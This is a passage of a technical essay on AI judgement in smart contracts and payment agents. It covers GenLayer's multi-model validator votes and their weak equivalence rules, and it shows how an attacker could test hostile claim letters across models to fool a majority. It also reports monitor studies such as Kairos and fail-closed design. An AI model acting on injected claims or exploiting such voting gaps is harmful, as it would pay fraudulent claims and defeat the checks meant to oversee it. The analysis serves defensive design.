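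Forshtat and colleagues describe several ways a check that runs during the transaction can fail. If it compares a trade with a price that the same transaction can influence, an attacker can move the price first and make a bad trade look fair. The wallet should therefore fix the minimum amounts and permitted payees when it signs. The checking contract mustn't be upgradeable, or the transaction could replace its code before the check runs. An attacker could also fill the transaction with thousands of cheap log entries so that the check runs out of gas, and the wallet must treat running out of gas as a failed check. Even a perfect check covers only its own transaction, so it can't stop a thief from using an old token approval in another one.

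In the forum thread on *EIP-7906*, a developer from Phylax says his company has been working on user-defined checks that run after every state change. Another proposal, *EIP-draft*, would have users sign a list of the log entries a transaction must or must not produce, with ranges to allow for price changes. Wallets can interpret logs more easily than raw storage, but contracts can write false logs.

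### The insurer checks what the customer received

The insurer has much less exposure to drift than a trader. It pays a fixed benefit in a dollar token, and its contract already tests the caps and looks up the payee when the payment executes. It can add a post-condition for the amount the customer receives:

```
before = token.balanceOf(payee)
token.transfer(payee, amount)
require(token.balanceOf(payee) - before >= amount)
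```

If the token's issuer introduced a transfer fee, the third line would revert the payment instead of letting the customer receive less than they were owed under the policy. It would also catch a failed transfer when the token returns "false" instead of reverting.

The flight check still happens off the chain. An airline might list a flight as cancelled by mistake and correct the record after the policy service has approved the claim but before the contract pays. The insurer could make each approval expire after ten minutes, which would shorten this gap but not eliminate it. An oracle could instead write cancellations to the chain, and the contract could read the record in the same transaction that pays the customer. The record would then be as current as the oracle's last update, and no correction on the chain could happen between the check and the payment.

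## Can a vote among several models replace fixed rules?

A flight record can't settle every insurance claim. Suppose a plane takes off but returns to its departure airport because of a storm. The airline records that the flight departed, but the passengers never reached their destination. Whether the policy should count this as a cancellation is a matter of interpretation, and the insurer's code can only apply the answer its programmers wrote in advance. The developers of GenLayer, the blockchain whose validators run language models, would put such questions to a vote among several models.

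### Questions that code can't answer

GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* (May 2025) accepts that ordinary smart contracts work well for transfers and swaps. It argues that developers have so far had to send harder questions to outside oracles and people, or avoid them. Its examples include whether a tweet was offensive and whether a grant proposal fits an organisation's mission.

The alternatives can be slow and expensive. GenLayer says a dispute on UMA, where token holders vote, can take up to 98 hours and cost $4,000 to $100,000, compared with less than an hour and typically under a dollar on its own network. These are a competitor's figures, but even a much smaller difference would matter for minor disputes. According to Forbes Croatia's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud* (July 2026), GenLayer Labs' chief executive, Albert Castellana, is thinking of cases such as a $10,000 dispute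 that wouldn't justify hiring a lawyer.

### From a proposal to a final result

A GenLayer transaction that needs a model's judgement goes through these stages:

1. The network randomly selects five validators and makes one of them the leader. Validators with a larger stake (money deposited as security) have a better chance of selection, as GenLayer's *Transaction Processing* explains.
2. The leader runs the contract, including any questions to its language model, and proposes a result.
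3. The other validators run the same contract with their own models, compare their answers with the leader's and submit encrypted votes.
4. The validators reveal their votes. If a majority agrees, the transaction becomes "Accepted". If not, a new leader tries. If every leader fails, the transaction becomes "Undetermined" and the contract's state doesn't change.
5. During a "Finality Window", anyone can post a bond and appeal.
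6. Once the window closes without an appeal, or the last appeal ends, the result is "Finalized" and nobody can change it.

An appeal brings in new validators, who decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes a result and the enlarged group votes on it. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, the number of validators doubles each round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Successful appellants receive a reward, and unsuccessful ones may lose their bond.

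Validators also earn rewards for voting with the majority and pay penalties for voting against it. This discourages careless voting but doesn't reward being right. A validator whose model detects an injection will lose money by objecting if the same injection fools most of the other validators' models. Validators could also save money by approving every proposal without running a model. In GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* (January 2026), the developers estimated that fees of 60 to 100 times the cost of running the model would make this unprofitable, and planned to test the estimate.

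### When two answers count as the same

Two models rarely word an answer identically, so the contract's developer writes an equivalence rule for how closely a validator's answer must match the leader's. The options for this rule in GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* are open to different attacks, even when every validator follows the rule.

| Equivalence rule | When a validator accepts | What an attacker could still get through |
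|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | The outputs are identical | A false answer that most of the models give |
| Selected fields | The decision matches, whatever the explanation | Any text in the leader's explanation |
| Numerical tolerance | The numbers are close, such as within 2% for a price | An error within the tolerance |
| Comparison by a model | A model finds the two answers equivalent | Text in an answer that misleads the comparing model |
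| Review against the source | A model finds that the leader's answer fits the source | An injection in the source |

The contract receives the leader's version of an accepted answer, so a rule that tolerates small differences between answers can change the outcome. Suppose a contract pays for work that scores at least 7 out of 10, and its rule accepts scores that differ by one point. If the leader's model gives the work a 7 and the four validators' models give it a 6, all four validators accept the leader's answer. The contract then pays, although four of the five models scored the work below 7. To avoid this, the validators could compare the decision to pay or refuse instead of the score.

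GenLayer warns developers against a rule that checks only the form of the leader's answer, because the leader then decides alone. A schema that accepts a valid but false value has the same weakness. Developers can also turn equivalence off to save fees, but they then trust the leader without the protection of a vote.

### Rewording the input

GenLayer validators can also process the text before their models read it, which GenLayer calls "greyboxing". GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* (October 2024) describes paraphrasing the text, splitting it into different tokens and flagging text with high perplexity, to which a language model assigns low probability. Each validator should use different settings, so that an attacker has no single version to prepare for.

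These methods should work best against attacks that depend on exact wording or strings of odd characters. They are less useful against a fluent false statement, such as a claim in a letter that the insurer has suspended its rules this month, because a good paraphrase will preserve the claim.

GenLayer's advice to restrict user inputs is sensible, but it conflicts with the reason for using a model. To judge the case of the turned-back flight, a model might need to read a letter from the passenger about what happened afterwards, and the passenger has a stake in the answer.

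### What GenLayer has tested

GenLayer planned three test networks before its main one. Asimov tests the infrastructure, Bradbury tests the models, and Clarke is the release candidate. The developers' roadmap scheduled the final security audits for after Clarke was running. According to the roadmap, some projects were already using Studio, a centralised simulation of GenLayer, in production. Users of those projects must trust whoever runs the simulation, since it has no independent validators to outvote a dishonest operator.

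By July 2026, Forbes Croatia had reported limited use of Internet Court, GenLayer's main application, which settles disputes between AI agents. For example, the social platform Collective Memory uses GenLayer when someone disputes an image. Internet Court works without the human review that GenLayer suggests for critical decisions.

GenLayer supports its claims about injection with a theorem about juries, not with measured attack success rates. When it announced Bradbury, its developers were still working out how to measure the effect of correlated mistakes. They also planned to invite the public to attack a contract called Wizard of Coin. The contest would be useful, but an independent test should also let skilled attackers test and revise their text against the whole group of validators.

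### Five votes under three assumptions

The theorem is Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, provided each is right more than half the time. Let p be the probability that a hostile letter fools any one model. If the models make independent mistakes, the probability that the letter fools at least three out of five is

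P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If p is 0.1, P is about 0.0086. The vote therefore reduces the attacker's chance from one in 10 to about one in 117.

A vote helps much less if some letters fool every model. Suppose 5% of letters do, and each of the rest has an independent 10% chance of fooling each model. The probability that a majority of five models is wrong is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 0.058. Adding more models can't reduce it below 0.05. If p, the chance of fooling each model, is 0.6, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single model. The table also shows the effect of an appeal that increases the group to 11.

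| Assumption | One model fooled | At least 3 of 5 fooled | At least 6 of 11 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.0086 | 0.0003 |
| 5% of letters fool all, otherwise p = 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| Independent, p = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

With 1,000 validators and p = 0.6, the attacker would almost certainly win. These calculations treat a transaction as a single vote and ignore leader changes, but they show how much GenLayer's protection depends on the letters attackers choose to send.

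### Attackers choose the probabilities

A 10% success rate would be an average across hostile letters. An attacker can write 1,000 versions, test them on the popular models and submit only the one that fools the most models. GenLayer says its validators might use GPT, Llama or Claude, and he can run or rent all three. The letter he submits could therefore have a p of 0.6, even if almost all of his drafts failed.

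GenLayer suggests that people looking for wrong results to appeal could run a strong model off-chain to predict how the validators would vote. An attacker could make the same prediction before submitting anything. His prediction would be imperfect because he wouldn't know each validator's greyboxing settings, and some validators might run private models that he can't rent.

Random selection stops the attacker from knowing which validators will judge his letter, but each new claim brings a new selection. Suppose validators with 40% of the stake run a model that his letter always fools, and the letter never fools the others. He then has about a 32% chance of getting at least three vulnerable validators out of five. If he can submit five separate claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 85%. An appeal would help, because most validators in a larger group would probably run models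 that the letter doesn't fool.

A p of 0.6 may be much too pessimistic for the best current models. Willison reported that about 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Opus 4.6. But validators can save money by using smaller models, and GenLayer encourages them to fine-tune cheap ones for contracts that run thousands of times a day.

### Do the same words fool different models?

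The vote helps much less if a letter that fools one model usually fools the others. GenLayer acknowledges this risk in its Bradbury announcement. It says a majority vote is "not enough" because researchers have found universal injections that break all language models and may find more. It doesn't name those attacks or say how often they work.

Zscaler's fake licence page, which led four of 26 models to pay, is a rough example. If a network drew five different models at random from those 26, the vulnerable ones would form a majority in only 1.4% of draws. A vote would therefore have been a good defence against that page, though an attacker could revise it to work on more models. Two of the four vulnerable models came from Google and two from Meta, which may mean that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses.

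Voting would not have stopped the group-chat attacks in Zhao and colleagues' test, because they succeeded against all five models. The cause was probably a labelling fault in the software around the models. GenLayer's validators also share software, since they all run the same contract with the same prompt. If that prompt doesn't distinguish the claimant's letter from the insurer's instructions, using models from five companies may not help.

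Running the same model five times adds even less protection, because five copies of a model as stable as Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in Wen and colleagues' Polymarket study would usually make the same mistake. GenLayer nevertheless counts different random seeds and temperatures (settings that affect how much a model's answers vary) as diversity. It has also considered rewarding validators for using less popular models, which could help, although those models may also be easier to fool.

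### A receipt for the wrong answer

Gensyn, another network for AI judgements, uses verified inference, which proves that a particular model produced a particular answer. Gensyn argues in Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* that AI judgement is hard to trust because the same model can give different outputs on different hardware, and nobody can confirm which model an operator used. Its software produces identical results on all supported hardware, and each decision comes with a receipt that lets anyone rerun it.

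A receipt would reveal an unannounced change of model, like the one in Juels and Moroney's ticket example. It would also expose an operator who ran a cheaper model or altered the answer.

The receipt shows that the model gave a particular answer to a particular input, but not that the input is true or that the answer is the right decision. If a letter falsely reports a cancelled flight and persuades the model to answer PAY, anyone who repeats the calculation will also get PAY, and the receipt will be valid.

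Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, describes the same limit in the proofs of Oraclize, an early oracle service. Caldarelli concludes that AI can help filter and interpret outside information but can't remove the need to trust some source of it. A vote has this limit too. If five honest validators read the same forged hotel receipt, they may all reasonably accept it.

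Exact reproducibility can also help an attacker test an attack in advance. Herald Business' *젠신, 메인넷 출시…AI 정보 시장 플랫폼 '델파이' 운영 개시* reported in April 2026 that the creator of a market on Delphi, Gensyn's platform for betting on questions, names beforehand the model that will judge the outcome. If an attacker can get that model and predict the rest of its input, he can revise his text until the model gives the answer he wants. Because the software always produces the same result from the same input, he then knows that the text will also work when the model judges the market. He would be less certain of this with GenLayer, which uses a mixture of models and settings.

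### A vote with at most $500 at stake

The insurer can use a vote for unclear cases while keeping its coded rules. The policy service first checks the flight record, then approves ordinary cancellations and refuses claims for flights that reached their destination. If the plane turned back or landed somewhere else, the service requests a PAY or REFUSE decision from GenLayer. The equivalence rule requires the decisions to match exactly, and the leader's answer has no field for an explanation. The insurer's payment contract still applies its payee register, $500 limit and $5,000 daily cap.

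If 12 insured customers were on the turned-back flight, the insurer could lose at most $6,000 over two days, even if attackers won every vote. Without the coded limits, a single fooled vote might release the contract's whole balance. Voting doesn't change the worst-case loss, but it can change how often the insurer loses money. If a hostile letter about an eligible flight has a 10% chance of fooling each model, it costs the insurer an average of $50 with one model and $4.28 with five independent ones. If 5% of letters fool every model, the average with five is $29. If the chance of fooling each model is 60%, the average loss rises from $300 with one model to $341 with five independent ones.

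GenLayer's supporters could reply that coded rules can be wrong too. If the programmers had never considered a plane turning back, a deterministic check would refuse every passenger on that flight, however often they applied. It couldn't detect the mistake, because it had followed its rule correctly. An appeal lets a passenger explain why the case is unusual and get a larger group to reconsider it. This is an advantage over code that offers no review, though an insurance employee could also review the case.

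An appeal can correct a mistake only if somebody notices it before the Finality Window closes and thinks the case is worth a bond. A refused customer has a reason to appeal, but if the bond were $1,000, few people would risk it over a $500 claim. Nobody who benefits from a false payment will appeal it, so the insurer has to review approvals itself and wait until a result is final before paying. A dishonest claimant can also appeal a refusal, and if his letter fools most of the models, each larger group that reviews the claim is more likely to approve it.

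## What should happen when a check fails or no answer arrives?

If GenLayer's validators can't reach a majority on whether a turned-back flight counts as cancelled, the transaction may end as "Undetermined", leaving the insurer with no decision to act on. The insurer has the same problem if its model service goes offline or its flight data stops updating. A fail-closed system refuses the protected action when a check fails, produces an error or doesn't answer, while a fail-open system allows it.

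The argument for failing closed goes back at least to 1975, when the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight principles for protecting information. The principle is that a system should deny access unless a rule explicitly grants it. They reasoned that a mistake in such a rule tends to lock somebody out, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

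### Six failures and how to respond

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a fail-closed filter for what programmers send to AI coding tools. The filter blocks the text if its model doesn't answer within ten seconds, can't be reached, or returns a verdict the software can't read or recognise. It is designed this way because leaked data can't be recalled, whereas a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer. The same reasoning applies to most payments, because a customer can resubmit a refused claim but the insurer can't take back a completed transfer.

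| Failure | Safe response | Shortcut to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't answer in time | Record no decision, retry a few times, then refer the case to a person | Reusing the model's last answer |
| The output doesn't match the schema | Discard all of it and record no decision | Searching the text for the word PAY |
| Models or data sources disagree | Leave the money where it is and refer the case | Asking again until the answer is PAY |
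| The price is too old | Refuse actions that depend on the price | Assuming that the price hasn't changed |
| The policy service is unavailable | Sign nothing | Signing because a similar payment passed earlier |
| The simulation fails | Refuse, and record whether the transaction or the simulator failed | Treating an empty result as "no harmful effects" |

Retries need a limit. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, warns that recovery software can retry forever without a clear stopping point. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which a guard tells the agent what was wrong with its proposed action and lets it try again. After a set number of failures, the guard blocks the action permanently and sends a person the full history.

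Limiting retries also matters for security. If a hostile letter has an independent 10% chance of fooling the model each time, asking five times and accepting any PAY raises the attacker's chance to 41%. The software can safely ask again after a timeout, but it should not ask again after the model answers REFUSE.

### Code that fails open by accident

Programmers can write fail-open code without meaning to. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. The programs had checks before and after the call in 82% of these places, but only 5.3% met every expected requirement. That figure depends partly on how demanding the requirements were. An AI agent derived them from a description of each task, without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked its work.

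One of the 40 agents, the coding agent Codewhale, runs a model's reply as Python if the reply contains a certain kind of code block. Weng and colleagues found that it checks whether the reply contains code, but not whether anyone approved running it. Across the agents, they identified 60 ways missing or weak checks could lead to harm, and 38 of these worked in running programs. Enforcing the missing requirement in code stopped all 38.

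A smart contract can also go ahead without anyone's approval. Here the insurer's contract asks a second contract, a fraud screener, about each claim:

```
bool flagged = false;
try screener.isFlagged(claim) returns (bool answer) {
    flagged = answer;
} catch {}
require(!flagged);
pay(claim);
```

If the screener reverts, the empty "catch" block discards the error, "flagged" remains false, and the contract pays. The safer version asks for permission:

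```
bool cleared = false;
try screener.isCleared(claim) returns (bool answer) {
    cleared = answer;
} catch {}
require(cleared);
pay(claim);
```

The same error now leaves "cleared" false, and the contract refuses the claim. Both versions handle the error the same way, so a reviewer who looked only for missing error handling could overlook the difference.

Code can also mistake a missing value for permission. According to Solidity's documentation, every variable starts with all its bytes set to zero. For an enum, a type with a fixed list of named values, zero means the first name on the list. Consider two ways to define the insurer's decisions:

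```
enum Decision { PAY, REFER, REFUSE }
enum Decision { NONE, REFUSE, REFER, PAY }
```

A claim that nobody has judged has the value PAY under the first definition and NONE under the second. Putting REFUSE first would also prevent the payment, but a customer who had been refused would have the same value as one who was still waiting.

Dates and prices can cause the same problem. Contracts count time in seconds from 1970, so a release date left unset is zero, and a check that the date has passed succeeds immediately. Solidity's documentation includes an example contract that returns a price of 0 and a success flag of "false" when its price feed fails. A program that ignored the flag would treat the asset as worthless.

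A guard can disappear without causing an error. Solidity's low-level calls return "true" if no contract exists at the address. A wallet that calls its guard this way and treats "true" as approval may therefore approve everything if an upgrade leaves the wrong address in its settings. Upgrades can also drop a guard altogether, as happened when Bankr's developers rewrote their agent without its block on Grok's replies.

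Retries are dangerous if they start partway through the process. For example, a background job might rebuild a failed swap with a lower minimum price and send the new version to the signer unchecked. The job should submit it as a new proposal instead. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots controlled by language models, warns against carrying out the model's raw action when the authorisation program has crashed, and recommends making that program a mandatory step before any movement. The insurer can apply the same rule by having its signer require a fresh approval from the policy service for every payment.

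An operator can look for these faults on a test network by switching off each component in turn, submitting a payment and confirming that no money moves.

### What a revert leaves behind

A revert erases even the contract's own record of the failure. If a contract adds one to a count of failed claims and then reverts, the count returns to its old value. To keep the record, the contract has to save it and finish normally without paying.

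Catching an error can leave a job half done. A wallet might swap dollars for ETH and then pay a supplier in the same transaction. If the wallet catches an error in the payment and continues, the swap still takes effect, and the owner holds ETH that she wanted only to pay the supplier. If she wants both steps or neither, the wallet should let the error revert the whole transaction.

A revert can't undo anything outside the blockchain. If the insurer emails a customer to say that it has paid and the payment then reverts, the customer still has the email. The insurer should therefore send the email only after the payment is final.

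Approvals given as signed messages need more care. When a token accepts such a message, it records its use on the chain. If the transaction reverts, that record disappears too, and anyone who has the message can submit it again. The signer should give each message a short expiry time, and the owner should have a way to cancel it on the chain.

### Holding an action while the agent continues

Sometimes a check is inconclusive because the important evidence comes later. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can hold an action while the agent continues working. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and the monitor controls the files and network connections through which the agent can affect anything outside it.

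For each action, a written policy gives one of three verdicts:

- Release: the values that steer the action, such as the recipient, come from trusted sources, and any sensitive data may go to that destination.
- Refuse: the operator has explicitly forbidden the action.
- Defer: the policy can't settle the question.

Kairos saves deferred file changes in a copy that only the agent can see. It holds outgoing requests and gives the agent a temporary substitute for the reply. If the agent can't continue without the real reply, the monitor has to decide immediately. Otherwise it waits until just before a held action would become irreversible. A reviewer, by default another language model, then reads the record of what the agent did and releases or refuses the action. The reviewer can't override a refusal by the policy. If the reviewer's model fails or its answer is unreadable, the software counts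 that as a refusal.

In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent reads a web guide with instructions to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so Kairos defers the installation. When the agent commits its code, the script tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks this, which gives the reviewer good evidence for discarding the script.

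Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo's office tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They also tested a strict version that refused every action the policy couldn't approve.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Strict refusal | No measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

Refusing every doubtful action halved the number of completed tasks without a measurable gain in security. The policy provided most of the protection, while the reviewer allowed more tasks to be completed. In runs without attacks, the policy released 83% of the actions by itself, and the reviewer wrongly refused only one action.

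GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers connected the monitor to those tools instead of running the agents in the virtual machine. In another test, attackers rewrote their injections after each failure, and 8.8% succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The injections that succeeded against Kairos came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

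Holding actions also makes agents less useful. On a set of more open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their usefulness when they had to continue past one held action, but only 62% when they had to continue past two or more. Hempel and colleagues excluded attacks on availability from their threat model, so the results don't show how well Kairos would work if someone deliberately caused delays.

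A wallet agent could use this method for invoices, since a supplier can usually wait while the agent reads more of the owner's email. It is less suitable for trades, because the agent often needs to know how much it received before it can plan the next step, and the price can change while the trade waits. The monitor would have to repeat the simulation and price checks before releasing a held trade.

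### When refusing is expensive

The main objection to failing closed is that doing nothing can also lose money. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* acknowledges that its fail-closed default might cause failures when a robot has to act quickly. Financial deadlines create the same difficulty.

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh measured how often a guard blocks honest transactions by running five sessions of 40 random, harmless transactions each. When simulated traders kept exchange prices close to the oracle's prices, 183 of the 200 transactions passed. The session budget caused nine of the 17 refusals, and the limit on the loss per trade caused four. The other four were correct, because the agent had tried to withdraw more than the wallet had in a vault.

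When nothing brought exchange prices back towards the oracle's prices, only 155 transactions passed. Ghosh attributes this lower figure to the artificial test, in which the oracle's prices never changed. But real exchange and oracle prices can also diverge, especially when the market moves fast. A guard might therefore refuse the largest number of honest transactions just when delay is most expensive.

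For example, a lender might accept 10 ETH, worth $25,000, as security for an $18,000 loan. If the debt exceeds 80% of the ETH's value, the lender may sell the ETH to recover its money (a liquidation). ETH falls from $2,500 to $2,200, so the security is worth $22,000. The lender's wallet agent proposes a sale, but the guard refuses because its price data is an hour old. By the time fresh data arrives, ETH has fallen to $1,600. The sale brings in only $16,000, and the lender loses $2,000.

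A simple calculation seems to support failing open here. Let h be the share of proposals that are hostile, L the loss if a hostile one executes, and D the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing is cheaper on average if

h × L > (1 − h) × D.

If one proposal in 1,000 is hostile and would cost $10,000, the expected loss from letting an unchecked proposal through is $10. Refusing an invoice payment is then worthwhile if the delay costs $1, but refusing a liquidation is not if the delay costs $2,000.

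But h isn't fixed. If the wallet fails open during outages, an attacker can wait for an outage, or cause one, and submit his proposal then. h might be close to 1 among proposals made during outages. The lender needs a fallback whose worst-case loss is acceptable even if an attacker chooses when to trigger it.

For example, if the main price is more than ten minutes old, the lender's system could switch to a second source. It would still allow collateral to be sold only for overdue loans, set a minimum price and send the proceeds to the lender. If both prices were out of date, the system would block sales and new loans but let borrowers repay or add collateral, because neither action requires a price. *AuthGuard-R* similarly keeps a small set of emergency actions for robots, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position, and puts these actions under a separate policy with narrow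 conditions.

### Who gains from a missed deadline?

An escrow contract's default outcome can reward one party for preventing a decision. A client deposits $2,000, and a model judges whether the provider's work meets the agreed terms. If the model hasn't decided by Friday, the contract could refund the client, pay the provider or keep waiting. If the default were a refund, a client who expected to lose might submit a file that crashes the model's software. If the default were payment, a provider who expected to lose would have the same incentive. Waiting indefinitely would hurt whichever side deserved the money.

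Splitting the money doesn't solve this. If the provider has a probability p of winning and would receive a share d by default, blocking the verdict gains the provider an average of

$2,000 × (d − p).

With an equal split, d is 0.5. A provider with a 20% chance of winning would gain $600 by blocking the decision. If the provider had an 80% chance, the client would gain $600 by blocking it.

Each side should be responsible for its own evidence. A separate model session can read each file, so that the operator knows which file caused an error. The sender of that file gets one chance to replace it, after which the evaluator decides without it. Someone who submits an unreadable file then weakens only their own case. If the model service fails, the contract can extend the deadline and then refer the dispute to a person both sides chose in advance.

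### Blocking other people's transactions

An attacker may cause refusals without trying to steal the money. In the $10,000 swap from the discussion of state drift, Ghosh's guard required the full amount of ETH that the simulation predicted. If an attacker bought just $100 of ETH first, the agent would receive about 0.0014 ETH less, and the swap would revert. At a pool fee of 0.3%, buying and reselling that ETH would cost the attacker about 60 cents, plus network fees.

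Ghosh acknowledges that attackers can make the agent waste fees and fail at its tasks, although they can't use this to take more than the guard's limits allow. Most strangers would gain nothing by paying for such an attack, but a borrower might pay to delay the sale of his ETH if he expected the price to recover. The agent could accept slightly less ETH, if its loss limit allowed, or send the swap through a private channel so that the borrower couldn't see it in time.

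The price-feed example in Solidity's documentation is also easy to block. The contract counts errors and permanently stops using the feed after ten. Anyone can call the contract and choose the token, so if the feed returns an error for unknown tokens, one person could disable the contract for everyone by making ten bad requests. The example is meant to teach error handling. A real contract should count errors separately for each token and let the owner reset the count.

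Where possible, the person who causes a refusal should pay for it. The insurer could require a small deposit with each claim and keep it if the claim proved fraudulent, though even a refundable deposit might discourage honest customers. If nobody can identify the cause, the operator should bear the cost, because it chose the checks and can repair them. Otherwise an insurer would save money whenever its system failed.

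### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | When it is useful | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline with a coded default | Reliable data can settle the case | Blocking the decision to get the default |
| Refund | Both sides can return to their original positions | Keeping the finished work and getting the money back |
| Referral to a person | Cases are rare and can wait | Flooding the person with unusual cases |
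| Pause | An attack may be in progress | Stealing the pause key to stop honest payments |
| Reduced set of actions | Some actions are safe without the missing information | Causing a failure to block all the others |

A pause needs limits because it stops honest payments as well as theft. The key that starts one shouldn't be able to move money or change the rules, and the pause should end after a few days unless the owner renews it. Customers' deadlines should also stop running during the pause. Otherwise, if customers had 30 days to file a claim and the pause lasted 31, some would lose valid claims without a chance to submit them.

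### A valid claim that nobody decides

The insurer still has to deal with valid claims that get stuck. If its contract pays only after a PAY decision, a customer whose claim never gets an answer loses $500, and the insurer keeps it. The insurer could instead let customers collect overdue benefits themselves, using cancellation records that an oracle writes to the chain:

```
require(msg.sender == policyholder[policy])
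require(decision[policy] == NONE)
require(claimedAt[policy] != 0)
require(now > claimedAt[policy] + 14 days)
require(cancelled[flight[policy]])
```

The usual limits on payments would follow. Without the third line, a customer who had never filed a claim would appear to have been waiting since 1970. If the oracle has no record of the flight, the last line reads "false" and the contract does not pay. An attacker therefore can't get a false claim paid by keeping the model from answering.

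An employee would decide cases that the flight record can't settle, such as the turned-back flight. If the employee didn't answer within 30 days, the contract could pay automatically. This rule would fail open, but only for customers on flights that the oracle listed as turned back. The insurer would risk no more than it did by putting the same flight to a vote, and it could avoid a wrongful payment by answering in time.
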